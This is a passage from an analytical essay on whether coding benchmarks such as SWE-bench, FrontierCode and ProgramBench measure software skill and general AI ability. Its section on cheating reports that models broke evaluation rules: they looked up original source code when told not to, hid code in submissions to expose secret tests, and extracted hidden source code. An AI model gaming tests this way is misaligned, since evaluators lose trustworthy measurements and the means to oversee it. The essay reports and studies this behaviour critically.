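Predictions of a computer's behaviour can also help train another model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes SWE-World, a system that replaces the computer with a model trained to predict what commands and tests would return. A coding model trained with this system improved from 6.2% to 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The predictions were evidently good enough to learn from. Making them required a world model, but the coding model that learned from them may not have acquired one.

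### A proof that capable agents contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approached the question mathematically. They proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, however its developers built or trained it. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
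- The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and these probabilities never change.
- The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts goals made up of sequences of sub-goals, including a choice between two sequences. For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

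In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets and watches which side it takes. Suppose an unreliable software test passes with probability *p* each time it runs on the same code. The observer doesn't know *p* and gives the agent a choice of two goals. For either goal, the agent presses a button and then runs the test 100 times. If it pressed button 1, it succeeds if the test passes at most *r* times, and if it pressed button 2, it succeeds if the test passes more than *r* times.

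When *r* is 0, a competent agent presses button 2 unless the test almost never passes. When *r* is 100, it presses button 1. It switches somewhere in between, ideally around the median number of passes. If it switches at 30, *p* is about 0.3. By repeating this for every state and action, the observer can use the agent's choices alone to work out all the probabilities that govern the environment, so the agent must have contained that information.

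An agent that sometimes fails reveals the probabilities less precisely. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate of *p* is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *p* = 0.3 and the failure rate is 20%, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals with 101 sub-goals. For an agent that can handle only two, the limit is 0.72, which is too loose to be useful. A second theorem shows that an agent that pursues only immediate results can do so perfectly without containing a world model. The result therefore applies to agents that can carry out long jobs, the kind of work Warner and Kant have in mind.

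But the theorem shows only that an agent has a model of the environment in which it is competent. For an agent working in a software repository (a project's collection of files and their history), that environment consists of files, running programs and test results. The agent must contain information about how its edits affect the tests, but it need not contain anything about overtime in California, because the repository doesn't record whether an employee was paid lawfully. A theorist could enlarge the environment to include employers and courts, but the theorem would then apply only to agents that already achieve a wide range of goals involving them.

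Richens and colleagues also note that they proved only that the information is present, and that an agent might not use it to plan. Their assumptions fit real software loosely, since no agent sees the whole state of a large system. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose some actions at random. The bets still require the agent to commit itself with its first action, whereas a real coding agent could usually run the unreliable test a hundred times first and count the passes.

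### Good predictions from a bad map

A model that predicts well on ordinary cases may still have a poor world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show why in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A move is illegal only if the column is full, so a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves more than 99% of the time without keeping any record of the board.

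In their main experiment, they trained language models on lists of turns for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models then chose a legal next turn almost every time, and one trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. Two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, but this model scored only 0.10 out of 1 on a test of this.

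The weakness became obvious when Vafa and colleagues added detours. Replacing a random 1% of the model's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%. Replacing 10% cut it to 6%. They found a similar inconsistency in general-purpose language models. GPT-4 solved all their puzzles about how three people were seated, but when two sets of clues meant the same thing, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

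Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on random routes through the city. It handled detours much better, but they judged its map incoherent too, because streets drawn from its routes ran in impossible directions. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree about this model in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They could reliably identify 99.6% of the intersections from its internal activity. When they changed the activity that represented the taxi's position, the model usually chose its next turn as if the taxi were at the new position.

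According to Beckmann and colleagues, this model has a good internal map but sometimes loses track of its position, mainly late in a long ride when the destination is still far away. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. Code World Model made a similar mistake when it lost track of which command came next. In the shortest-route model, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections, and they agree with Vafa's group about that model.

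The contrast between the two models may be relevant to code. Finished programs, like shortest routes, rarely show what happens after a wrong turn. Records of agents at work include mistakes and dead ends, and Meta's team kept the failed attempts so its model could learn how the environment responds. Nobody has shown that the taxi-route result carries over to software, but if it does, reading more finished code may not be enough.

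### Why a repository is a forgiving world

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can often look instead of predicting. A software repository suits this approach unusually well. An agent can open any file or print the value of any variable. It can undo a bad edit by restoring an earlier version, which also makes training less expensive. The files mostly stay the same until somebody changes them, so the agent can take its time. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) similarly describes program execution as a way for agents to store, inspect and modify the state of their environment without tracking it internally. A coding agent can therefore do good work with a world model that would be too poor for safe driving or nursing.

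Errors in payroll software are much harder to notice and fix. If legislators change the overtime rules, a correct program can become wrong without anyone editing it. Underpaying an employee doesn't trigger an error message, and restoring last month's files doesn't correct the wages already paid.

Even within software, a repository's tests can miss damage that a change causes elsewhere. If a developer changes the format in which one program stores dates, that program's tests may pass while a separate billing program that reads the dates fails. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, trained language models to predict this kind of damage. To produce the training data, they tried several changes to a system, restoring it to the same starting state each time, and recorded which other components broke.

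The trained models' predictions scored 0.571 on artificial systems they had not seen, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms. A conventional method, which follows the recorded connections between components, scored 0.431. The conventional method was better where the records were complete, while the trained models were better at finding failures that spread through unrecorded connections. Failures of this hidden kind remained very hard to predict in real software libraries, where information about how each component used the changed code raised the score only from 0.142 to 0.198. Su and colleagues could reset their systems during training, but a company can't reset a live system after customers have used it, and running every affected program's tests after each change would take too long. An agent working on a live system therefore has to predict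 the damage before it makes the change.

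## How well do coding tests measure software development?

A coding score can be a sign of general ability only if it is a sign of skill at software development. Even for the best-known tests, which use real faults from real projects, someone has to decide in advance what counts as success. In the calendar job, the developer had to make the hardest decisions, such as whose time zone a weekly meeting follows, before anyone could have written a test for them.

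### How SWE-bench works and why OpenAI gave it up

Each SWE-bench task is based on a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program. The pull request resolved a bug report or feature request, and the project's maintainers merged it into the official version. The task starts from the project as it was before that change. A solution must pass every test in two hidden sets. The first set fails on the older version and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second passes both before and after the change, so it catches solutions that break something else.

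Some of the tests in SWE-bench were unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. Developers began quoting their scores on this selection, called SWE-bench Verified, whenever they released a model. The best score reached 80.9% by early 2026, compared with 1.96% on the full set in 2023. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

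OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model often failed. OpenAI began the review after progress slowed to six points in six months. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task is to make a tool that draws diagrams of programs take account of type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests call a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer chose and the task description never mentions, so a model that writes a working function under another name fails. In another task, the description covers one fault, but the tests check for three.

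About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were flawed, so a model without inside information could hardly have scored more than 84%. The leading models had nearly reached that score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

Some models' training data contained the tasks or their solutions, a problem researchers call contamination. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identification number of one task, the model reproduced details of the task's report and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these depended on a setting that the task's report doesn't name, and in its written reasoning, the model recalled which version of the software had introduced that setting.

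OpenAI recommended a newer test with longer tasks, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that a new audit found about 30% of the tasks were broken. If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models must have passed some of them. Some tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass, and on others a model may have guessed, or known, what the hidden tests required. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

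### Would the maintainers accept the code?

A repair can pass every test even if no maintainer would want it. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 changes by five AI models for *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Most of the changes had passed the hidden tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

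The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers and accepted only 68% of them, though all 47 had been merged into the projects. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other or change their minds, so METR treated 68% as a perfect result. A model whose changes were acceptable 34% of the time would therefore get 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' changes that passed the tests. Sometimes the code was only untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions, but sometimes it broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

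METR cautions that each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again, and that better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Other conditions favored the models. The tasks were small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, and METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although they would normally require them. The study is much better evidence about what a SWE-bench score means than about the limits of the models.

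METR's finding also conflicts a little with OpenAI's audit. METR showed the maintainers 31 changes, from 27 tasks, that had failed the automatic tests, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected change in only one task. OpenAI's engineers thought that unfair rejections were common among the hard tasks. Both may be right, since a bad change can also fail an unfair test, and 27 tasks is a small sample. METR used mostly Anthropic's models because they had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history. Anthropic's lead gave OpenAI a commercial motive for retiring the benchmark, but OpenAI says that it first noticed the contamination in its own models.

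In everyday use, maintainers also reject much of agents' work. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite data on 456,000 pull requests that agents opened in 61,000 projects. Acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%.

### Tests that ask for more

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to turn the maintainers' judgement into a score. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the marking criteria, which include "blockers", requirements a change must meet before they would merge it, and less important points of quality. A solution that fails any blocker gets zero, and any other solution gets a weighted share of the points.

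Programs do some of the grading, and a language model does the rest. One check runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired project, where they should fail, because a test that passes on the broken code doesn't detect the bug. Another check looks for changes to files the agent had no reason to edit.

The marking can be demanding. In one task, the agent has to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output, as the old code did. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker. Other programmers might call it a matter of taste, and a FrontierCode score does depend on the standards of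 a few dozen people, but contributors to their projects would have to meet those same standards.

In June, the best score on the 50 hardest tasks was 13.4%, by Claude Opus 4.8. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version from October. Its reference solutions change 67% more files on average than the previous version's, and its grading gives more weight to thoroughness, such as finding a second copy of a bug when the request mentions only one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on this version. The best score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, is 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are weighted, so they don't measure the share of a model's work that maintainers would merge.

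FrontierCode gives the agent an existing program to change, while *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has agents build whole programs. The agent gets a finished program, which it can run but whose source code it can't read, and the instructions for users. It then has to write new source code that behaves the same way, choosing the programming language and design itself. The 200 programs include small command-line tools and well-known systems such as the SQLite database, and the median program has 8,635 lines. The nearly 249,000 hidden tests check only what the program does, so they can't reject a good solution because of what it names a function.

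None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tried in May passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Models tended to put everything into one huge file with long functions, which human programmers avoid because it makes a program hard to maintain. ProgramBench doesn't penalize this, since its tests check only how a program behaves.

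ProgramBench gave agents at most six hours for each program. Epoch AI and METR built a similar test, MirrorCode, in which agents work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a best score of 56%. The extra time may partly explain why this is so much higher than ProgramBench's zero, but the tests use different programs, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

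Rebuilding a program requires much more planning and design than repairing one. Yang and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager what it should do. But running the program always gives an answer, and the requirements never change. The calendar developer couldn't rely on the customer in the same way, because the customer wanted weekly meetings but hadn't thought about what should happen to them in March.

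### What goes untested

Whether coding tests measure software development is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined the nine coding benchmarks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used to present their leading models in the autumn of 2026. They excluded one because its designers had published too little about it. The designers of only two of the other eight had clearly stated which ability they meant to measure, so Berndt and colleagues had to infer the intended ability from the tasks for the remaining six. Seven of the eight use a pass rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes acceptably.

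A high pass rate may be good evidence that an agent can write code to a given description, but according to Berndt and colleagues, it doesn't establish that the agent can understand requirements, design a system, review someone else's code or maintain a program. Some tests do cover some of these skills. SWE-Atlas, one of the eight tests in the study, includes questions about how a program works and tasks that involve reorganizing code, and ProgramBench, which was not in the study, requires design. But no agent in these tests questions a customer about an unclear request, or maintains a program for a year and has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier decisions. Brooks and Naur considered these activities central to the job.

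Berndt and colleagues ask for three kinds of evidence before anyone treats a score as a measure of software ability in general:

- *Factor structure.* Researchers would check whether scores for different activities, such as fixing bugs and reviewing code, rise and fall together. If they do, one number can reasonably stand for all of them. If they don't, an average hides the differences.
- *Prediction.* A score should predict something outside the test that people care about, such as how much of an agent's code is still in use a year later.
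- *Stability.* A score should stay roughly the same when someone repeats the measurement.

METR's study of maintainers is a small example of the second kind of evidence, and it found that the scores were too high. Berndt and colleagues did not check each benchmark's own documents for such evidence, and they say their findings don't prove any benchmark invalid.

Gorinova and colleagues argue that a test based on one programmer's solution is fair only if the request leaves the agent no real choice about how to do the work. But developers often ask agents to make such choices, for instance between two ways of organizing a program. This criticism applies most strongly to SWE-bench. Gorinova and colleagues would replace tests based on a single solution with checks of behaviour that any sound solution would pass, and add rules about design, such as reusing existing code instead of duplicating it.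 They admit that nobody yet knows how to describe a good program in a form that a machine can check without also dictating how to build it.

### One model, many scores

The stability that Berndt and colleagues ask for is hard to achieve, because the choice of harness affects the score. Gorinova and colleagues found much bigger differences between harnesses than Du and colleagues did. On the public rankings for Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and 79.8% in another, ForgeCode. That gap is comparable to the gap between one generation of models and the next. Scores also depend on how much computing power the tester allows, and even on chance.

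Gorinova and her co-authors work for Tessl, a coding-agent company, so they have a business interest in the idea that the model is only one of several components. But anyone can check their figures, which come from a public ranking. They want test organizers to publish the harness with every score and to require at least one run in which something other than the model changes. They also want separate tests for parts of the system, such as the background information the agent receives, because a failed task doesn't show which part caused the failure.

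Scores for complete agents are useful to someone buying a coding agent, who will use the whole agent. Gorinova and colleagues also consider these scores useful and want both kinds of test. But the scores are much weaker evidence of a model's general intelligence, because a lawyer who uses the same model will use it without ForgeCode.

### When the model cheats

Reward hacking distorts test scores as well as training. Yang and colleagues found this when they let four models use the internet during ProgramBench but told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges decided that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36% of the programs, usually by looking up the original source code. For the three models that cheated most, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the programs. Yang and colleagues stopped trying to detect cheating and blocked internet access instead.

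Cheating made it almost impossible for METR (2026) to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR expresses its results as a time horizon, the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. In some tasks it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs:

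| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers reliable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 by the usual rule. But counting a run with cheating as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for the estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that its tasks can't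 reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Breaking into a hidden set of tests takes considerable skill with computers, so these runs are hardly evidence of a weak programmer, though they are evidence that the model didn't follow the instructions. An employer would want to know both facts, and a single score can't express both. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* gives cheating attempts zero and publishes the rate of cheating separately. This works only for the cheating that the testers notice, and METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

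### What flawed tests can still show

METR doesn't conclude from its study of maintainers that benchmarks are worthless or that people should stop using them to compare models. A task that no model can solve lowers every model's score by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Unfair tests lower scores, so they can't explain a rise from 2% to 81%. Contamination could explain part of it, but the maintainers, who judged the code itself, also accepted more of the newer models' work. Their acceptance rate may have risen about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, though METR considers this evidence weak.

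Rankings are less safe when models are close together. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) announces a model that the company made by giving Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, further training on coding tasks. The table combines scores from that announcement with Cognition's later results:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
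| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 88.3% | 21.5% |

SWE-2 scores about as well as GPT-6 Astra on the older tests, and slightly higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but it is 19 and 31 points behind on the two newer ones. SWE-2 beats Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from, by roughly the same margin on all four tests (4.5 to 6.2 points), so the figures don't suggest that Cognition trained it to do well on the older kind of task. More likely, the older tests had too few tasks that only the strongest models could do, or Kimi K3 was already better suited to the older tasks. Either way, a buyer who relied on the older scores would have thought SWE-2 and GPT-6 Astra nearly equal.

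## Are models that code better also better at everything else?

If coding scores are a good measure of general intelligence, models with high coding scores should also do well at tasks unrelated to code. Researchers can check this without agreeing on what intelligence is, by comparing many models' scores on many benchmarks. They find that mostly the same models score highest. It is harder to tell why, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on the coding scores of future models.

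Epoch AI compared benchmarks two at a time, using the models that had scores on both. It calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for two from different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, then of two models, the one that does better on one benchmark also does better on the other about 80% of the time within a category and 75% across categories. Scores on one benchmark therefore predict how models rank on a different kind of benchmark almost as well as on one of the same kind.

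Some of these correlations may be based on as few as five models. Epoch AI also warns that the correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose scores span many years, because a model from 2025 would outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

### One factor behind many tests

A correlation covers only two tests. To summarize dozens at once, researchers often use principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component would account for all the variation if every test spaced the models out in the same way, but only about a tenth if there were ten tests with nothing in common and a large sample of models.

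Factor analysis is similar to this method, but it sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one test and estimates how strongly each test reflects whatever the tests share, as psychologists do for *g*. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied it to 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. In tests of people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

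Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor explains. These are seven of the ten benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | 0.926 | 86% |
| SciCode | Programs for scientific research | 0.922 | 85% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 | 76% |
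| Terminal-Bench | Work done through typed commands | 0.834 | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 0.825 | 68% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from specialists | 0.768 | 59% |

If one factor explains everything the tests share, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their loadings. For LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, that is about 0.76 (0.926 × 0.825). Across this large and mixed group of models, then, results on programming puzzles predict results on exam questions in subjects such as law and history quite well, which is good evidence for the measurement claim. Terminal-Bench is the closest of the three coding tests to a developer's daily work and has the lowest loading, but the difference is small.

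Epoch AI turns the common factor into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its basic formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three quantities:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Google DeepMind funded the paper that describes the method, and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI owns the index.

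Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the index, like IQ, ranks test-takers better than it measures the distances between them. The S-shaped curve in the formula is an assumption, and a different curve would fit the scores about as well but give different distances. Even a perfect correlation between coding scores and the index would therefore not show that a model with twice the coding score is twice as capable.

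### Better, or just newer and bigger?

Suppose a tester has coding and law scores for eight models. With coding first and law second, four old models score (20, 30), (30, 20), (20, 20) and (30, 30). Four new models score 60 points higher on both, at (80, 90), (90, 80), (80, 80) and (90, 90).

Among the old models, the two that scored 30 in coding scored 20 and 30 in law, and so did the two that scored 20 in coding. The correlation between coding and law is therefore zero among the old models, and it is also zero among the new ones. But when the tester pools all eight models, the correlation is 0.97, because each model is either 25 to 35 points above the overall average of 55 in both subjects or 25 to 35 points below it in both. The covariance is 900 and the variance of each test is 925, so the correlation is 900/925. Pooling also raises the first component's share of the variation from 50%,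 the lowest possible with two tests, to 99%.

A buyer could safely use the coding score to choose between an old model and a new one, but it wouldn't help them choose among the four new models for legal work. Nearly everyone who buys a model is choosing among new ones.

To check how much of the real pattern comes from the passage of time, Krakauer took 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. This step would remove the whole correlation in the imaginary example, but in the real data all the correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. So models that were good at coding for their time also tended to be good at other things for their time.

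A model's size, meaning its number of adjustable values, can lift all its scores together, as release date can. Companies often release a large model and a small, cheap one in the same month, and the large one is usually better at everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) adjusted for size using results on 19 short language and reasoning tasks. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did the same with 13 tasks from psychology, such as repeating digits backwards or keeping track of who believes what in a story. Its 54 models ranged from under half a billion adjustable values to 141 billion.

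| Study | What it removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | Share held by first component | 90% | 77% |
| Hou and colleagues | Size | Share held by first component | 39% | 27% |
| Kearns | Size | Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The percentages in different rows aren't directly comparable, because they depend on how many tests a study includes and how similar those tests are. Neither Kearns nor Hou and colleagues included a task that involves writing programs, so their results measure the strength of the general factor, not how closely coding follows it.

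Adjusting for model size may also remove some of the general ability a tester wants to measure, if larger models are more capable because they are larger. But the adjusted figures are still the relevant ones for choosing between two models of similar size and age, and they suggest that the usual figures make a coding score look more informative than it is.

### What is left over: "Claudiness"

A strong general factor can still leave room for consistent differences between companies. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variation in benchmark scores. The benchmarks that contributed most to this component all had positive and fairly similar weights, such as 0.30 for GPQA Diamond and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified.

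The second component was much smaller, and only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with random data. It gave positive weights to tests in which agents had to do office work in a simulated company, operate a desktop computer or build factories in a video game. The largest negative weights were on tests of understanding videos and predicting where a falling ball would land, and on the hardest tier of an advanced mathematics test. A colleague of the author recognized the pattern and said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

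A high score on "Claudiness" means that a model is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level would suggest. It may still be better at mathematics than most other models. The pattern doesn't imply that training a model to be a good agent makes it worse at vision or mathematics. All the large weights in the first component are positive, so any component unrelated to it will almost inevitably have both positive and negative weights.

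Krakauer's argument that models gain one ability at the expense of another has a similar problem. After removing the general component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the remaining scores had an average correlation of −0.24. But the benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so removing it was nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so if one is positive, some of the others must be negative. This arithmetic alone produces an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

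After the general component was removed, scores on HumanEval, an older test of writing short Python functions, correlated positively with scores on school arithmetic (0.53) and negatively with scores on graduate-level science (−0.68). So a model that was unusually good at short programs for its general level also tended to be unusually good at arithmetic, but relatively weak at science.

Epoch AI can also measure such differences directly with domain-specific versions of its index. These keep the benchmarks' difficulties fixed and re-estimate a model's capability from, say, its software scores alone (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). A model that scores 160 for software and 155 overall does as well on software tests as a typical model with an overall score of 160. The method can't show whether AI has progressed faster in software than in mathematics, because it scales scores in both domains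 to rise at the same pace as the general index.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used these versions in May and found that most generations of Claude had done better on software, and worse on mathematics, than their general level would predict. The mathematics gap may have been closing, since the mathematics values for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general values. A gap that lasts for several generations and then narrows could well reflect what a company chooses to work on.

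### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as companies began to build different kinds of model. The evidence comes from four benchmarks, on exam questions, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs:

| Period | Number of models | Share held by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
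| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, companies in 2023 were all using the same method, building larger models and training them on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later, some companies specialized in code or in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models did especially well at hard mathematics and science, which made them less like other models.

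This is plausible, but the samples are tiny. Four models can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Researchers normally test a component by comparing it with components from shuffled data, but Krakauer couldn't do this for the last period because it had as many benchmarks as models. In the two periods between March 2023 and September 2024, the same test found no evidence of a second factor. By late 2024, leading models had nearly reached full marks on some of these benchmarks, and when all the models score about 95%, the remaining differences are partly luck. The study doesn't cover models released after December 2025.

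The same caution applies to Krakauer's correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, which tests writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, which tests hard general knowledge. The figure may show only that HumanEval has become too easy to distinguish between recent models. Krakauer required only five models for each correlation, and because MMLU-Pro is fairly recent, the models with both scores are probably recent ones that are nearly perfect on HumanEval. Haznitrama and colleagues' much larger sample implies a correlation of about 0.76 between MMLU-Pro and a harder coding test, and HumanEval itself had one of the highest weights in Krakauer's own analysis of 19 models.

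### Two good correlations can make a poor one

Most of these studies compare one benchmark with another, but people who use coding as a proxy usually infer skill at software development from a coding test, and then general ability from that skill. Even if both relationships are strong, the coding test might not strongly indicate general ability.

Suppose the test correlates at 0.8 with software skill, and software skill correlates at 0.7 with general ability. It is tempting to multiply them and conclude that the test correlates at 0.56 with general ability. That is right only if whatever else affects the test score has nothing to do with general ability. Without that assumption, the two correlations set only these limits:

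0.8 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.56 ± 0.43

The test's correlation with general ability could therefore be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.99. It would be near 0.99 if the score also depended on abilities that matter everywhere, such as reading long instructions carefully. It would be near 0.13 if the rest of the score came mainly from heavy practice on similar tests, and the companies that gave their models the most practice had neglected everything else. Neither case is far-fetched, because coding tests leave out a lot and many models have trained on their tasks.

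Lewis argues that a higher score remains a sign of greater ability as long as the correlations along the chain are positive, but positive correlations aren't always enough. If the test correlated with software skill at 0.6 instead of 0.8, its correlation with general ability could be as low as −0.15. At that value, the model with the better coding score would be slightly more likely to be the less able one. The only way to narrow the range of possible correlations is to compare coding scores with performance in other fields. Haznitrama and colleagues compared them, but only with scores on other benchmarks. An employer who wants to know whether a good coding model gives sound legal advice would have to compare coding scores with the quality of actual legal advice.

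### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Even leading models differ widely in some important traits, such as what they do when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* measures this with factual questions. The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate was 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The two models' published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 differ by only about one point, so models that look equally good at coding can behave very differently when they don't know the answer.

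A low rate doesn't show that a model is capable. A tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the firm's list, at 1%, and a model that refused to answer anything would get 0%.

A coding benchmark reveals little about whether a model admits uncertainty instead of guessing. Hidden tests usually give zero both to a wrong guess and to an honest admission that the request is unclear, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. At work, a wrong guess can do real harm. A developer who guesses whose time zone a weekly meeting should follow may make half the participants join at the wrong time, and a lawyer who invents a precedent may lose the case. Hendrycks and colleagues count recalling facts without inventing them as part of general intelligence, so coding benchmarks miss part of it even under a definition that leaves out character and motives.

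### Two explanations for the same scores

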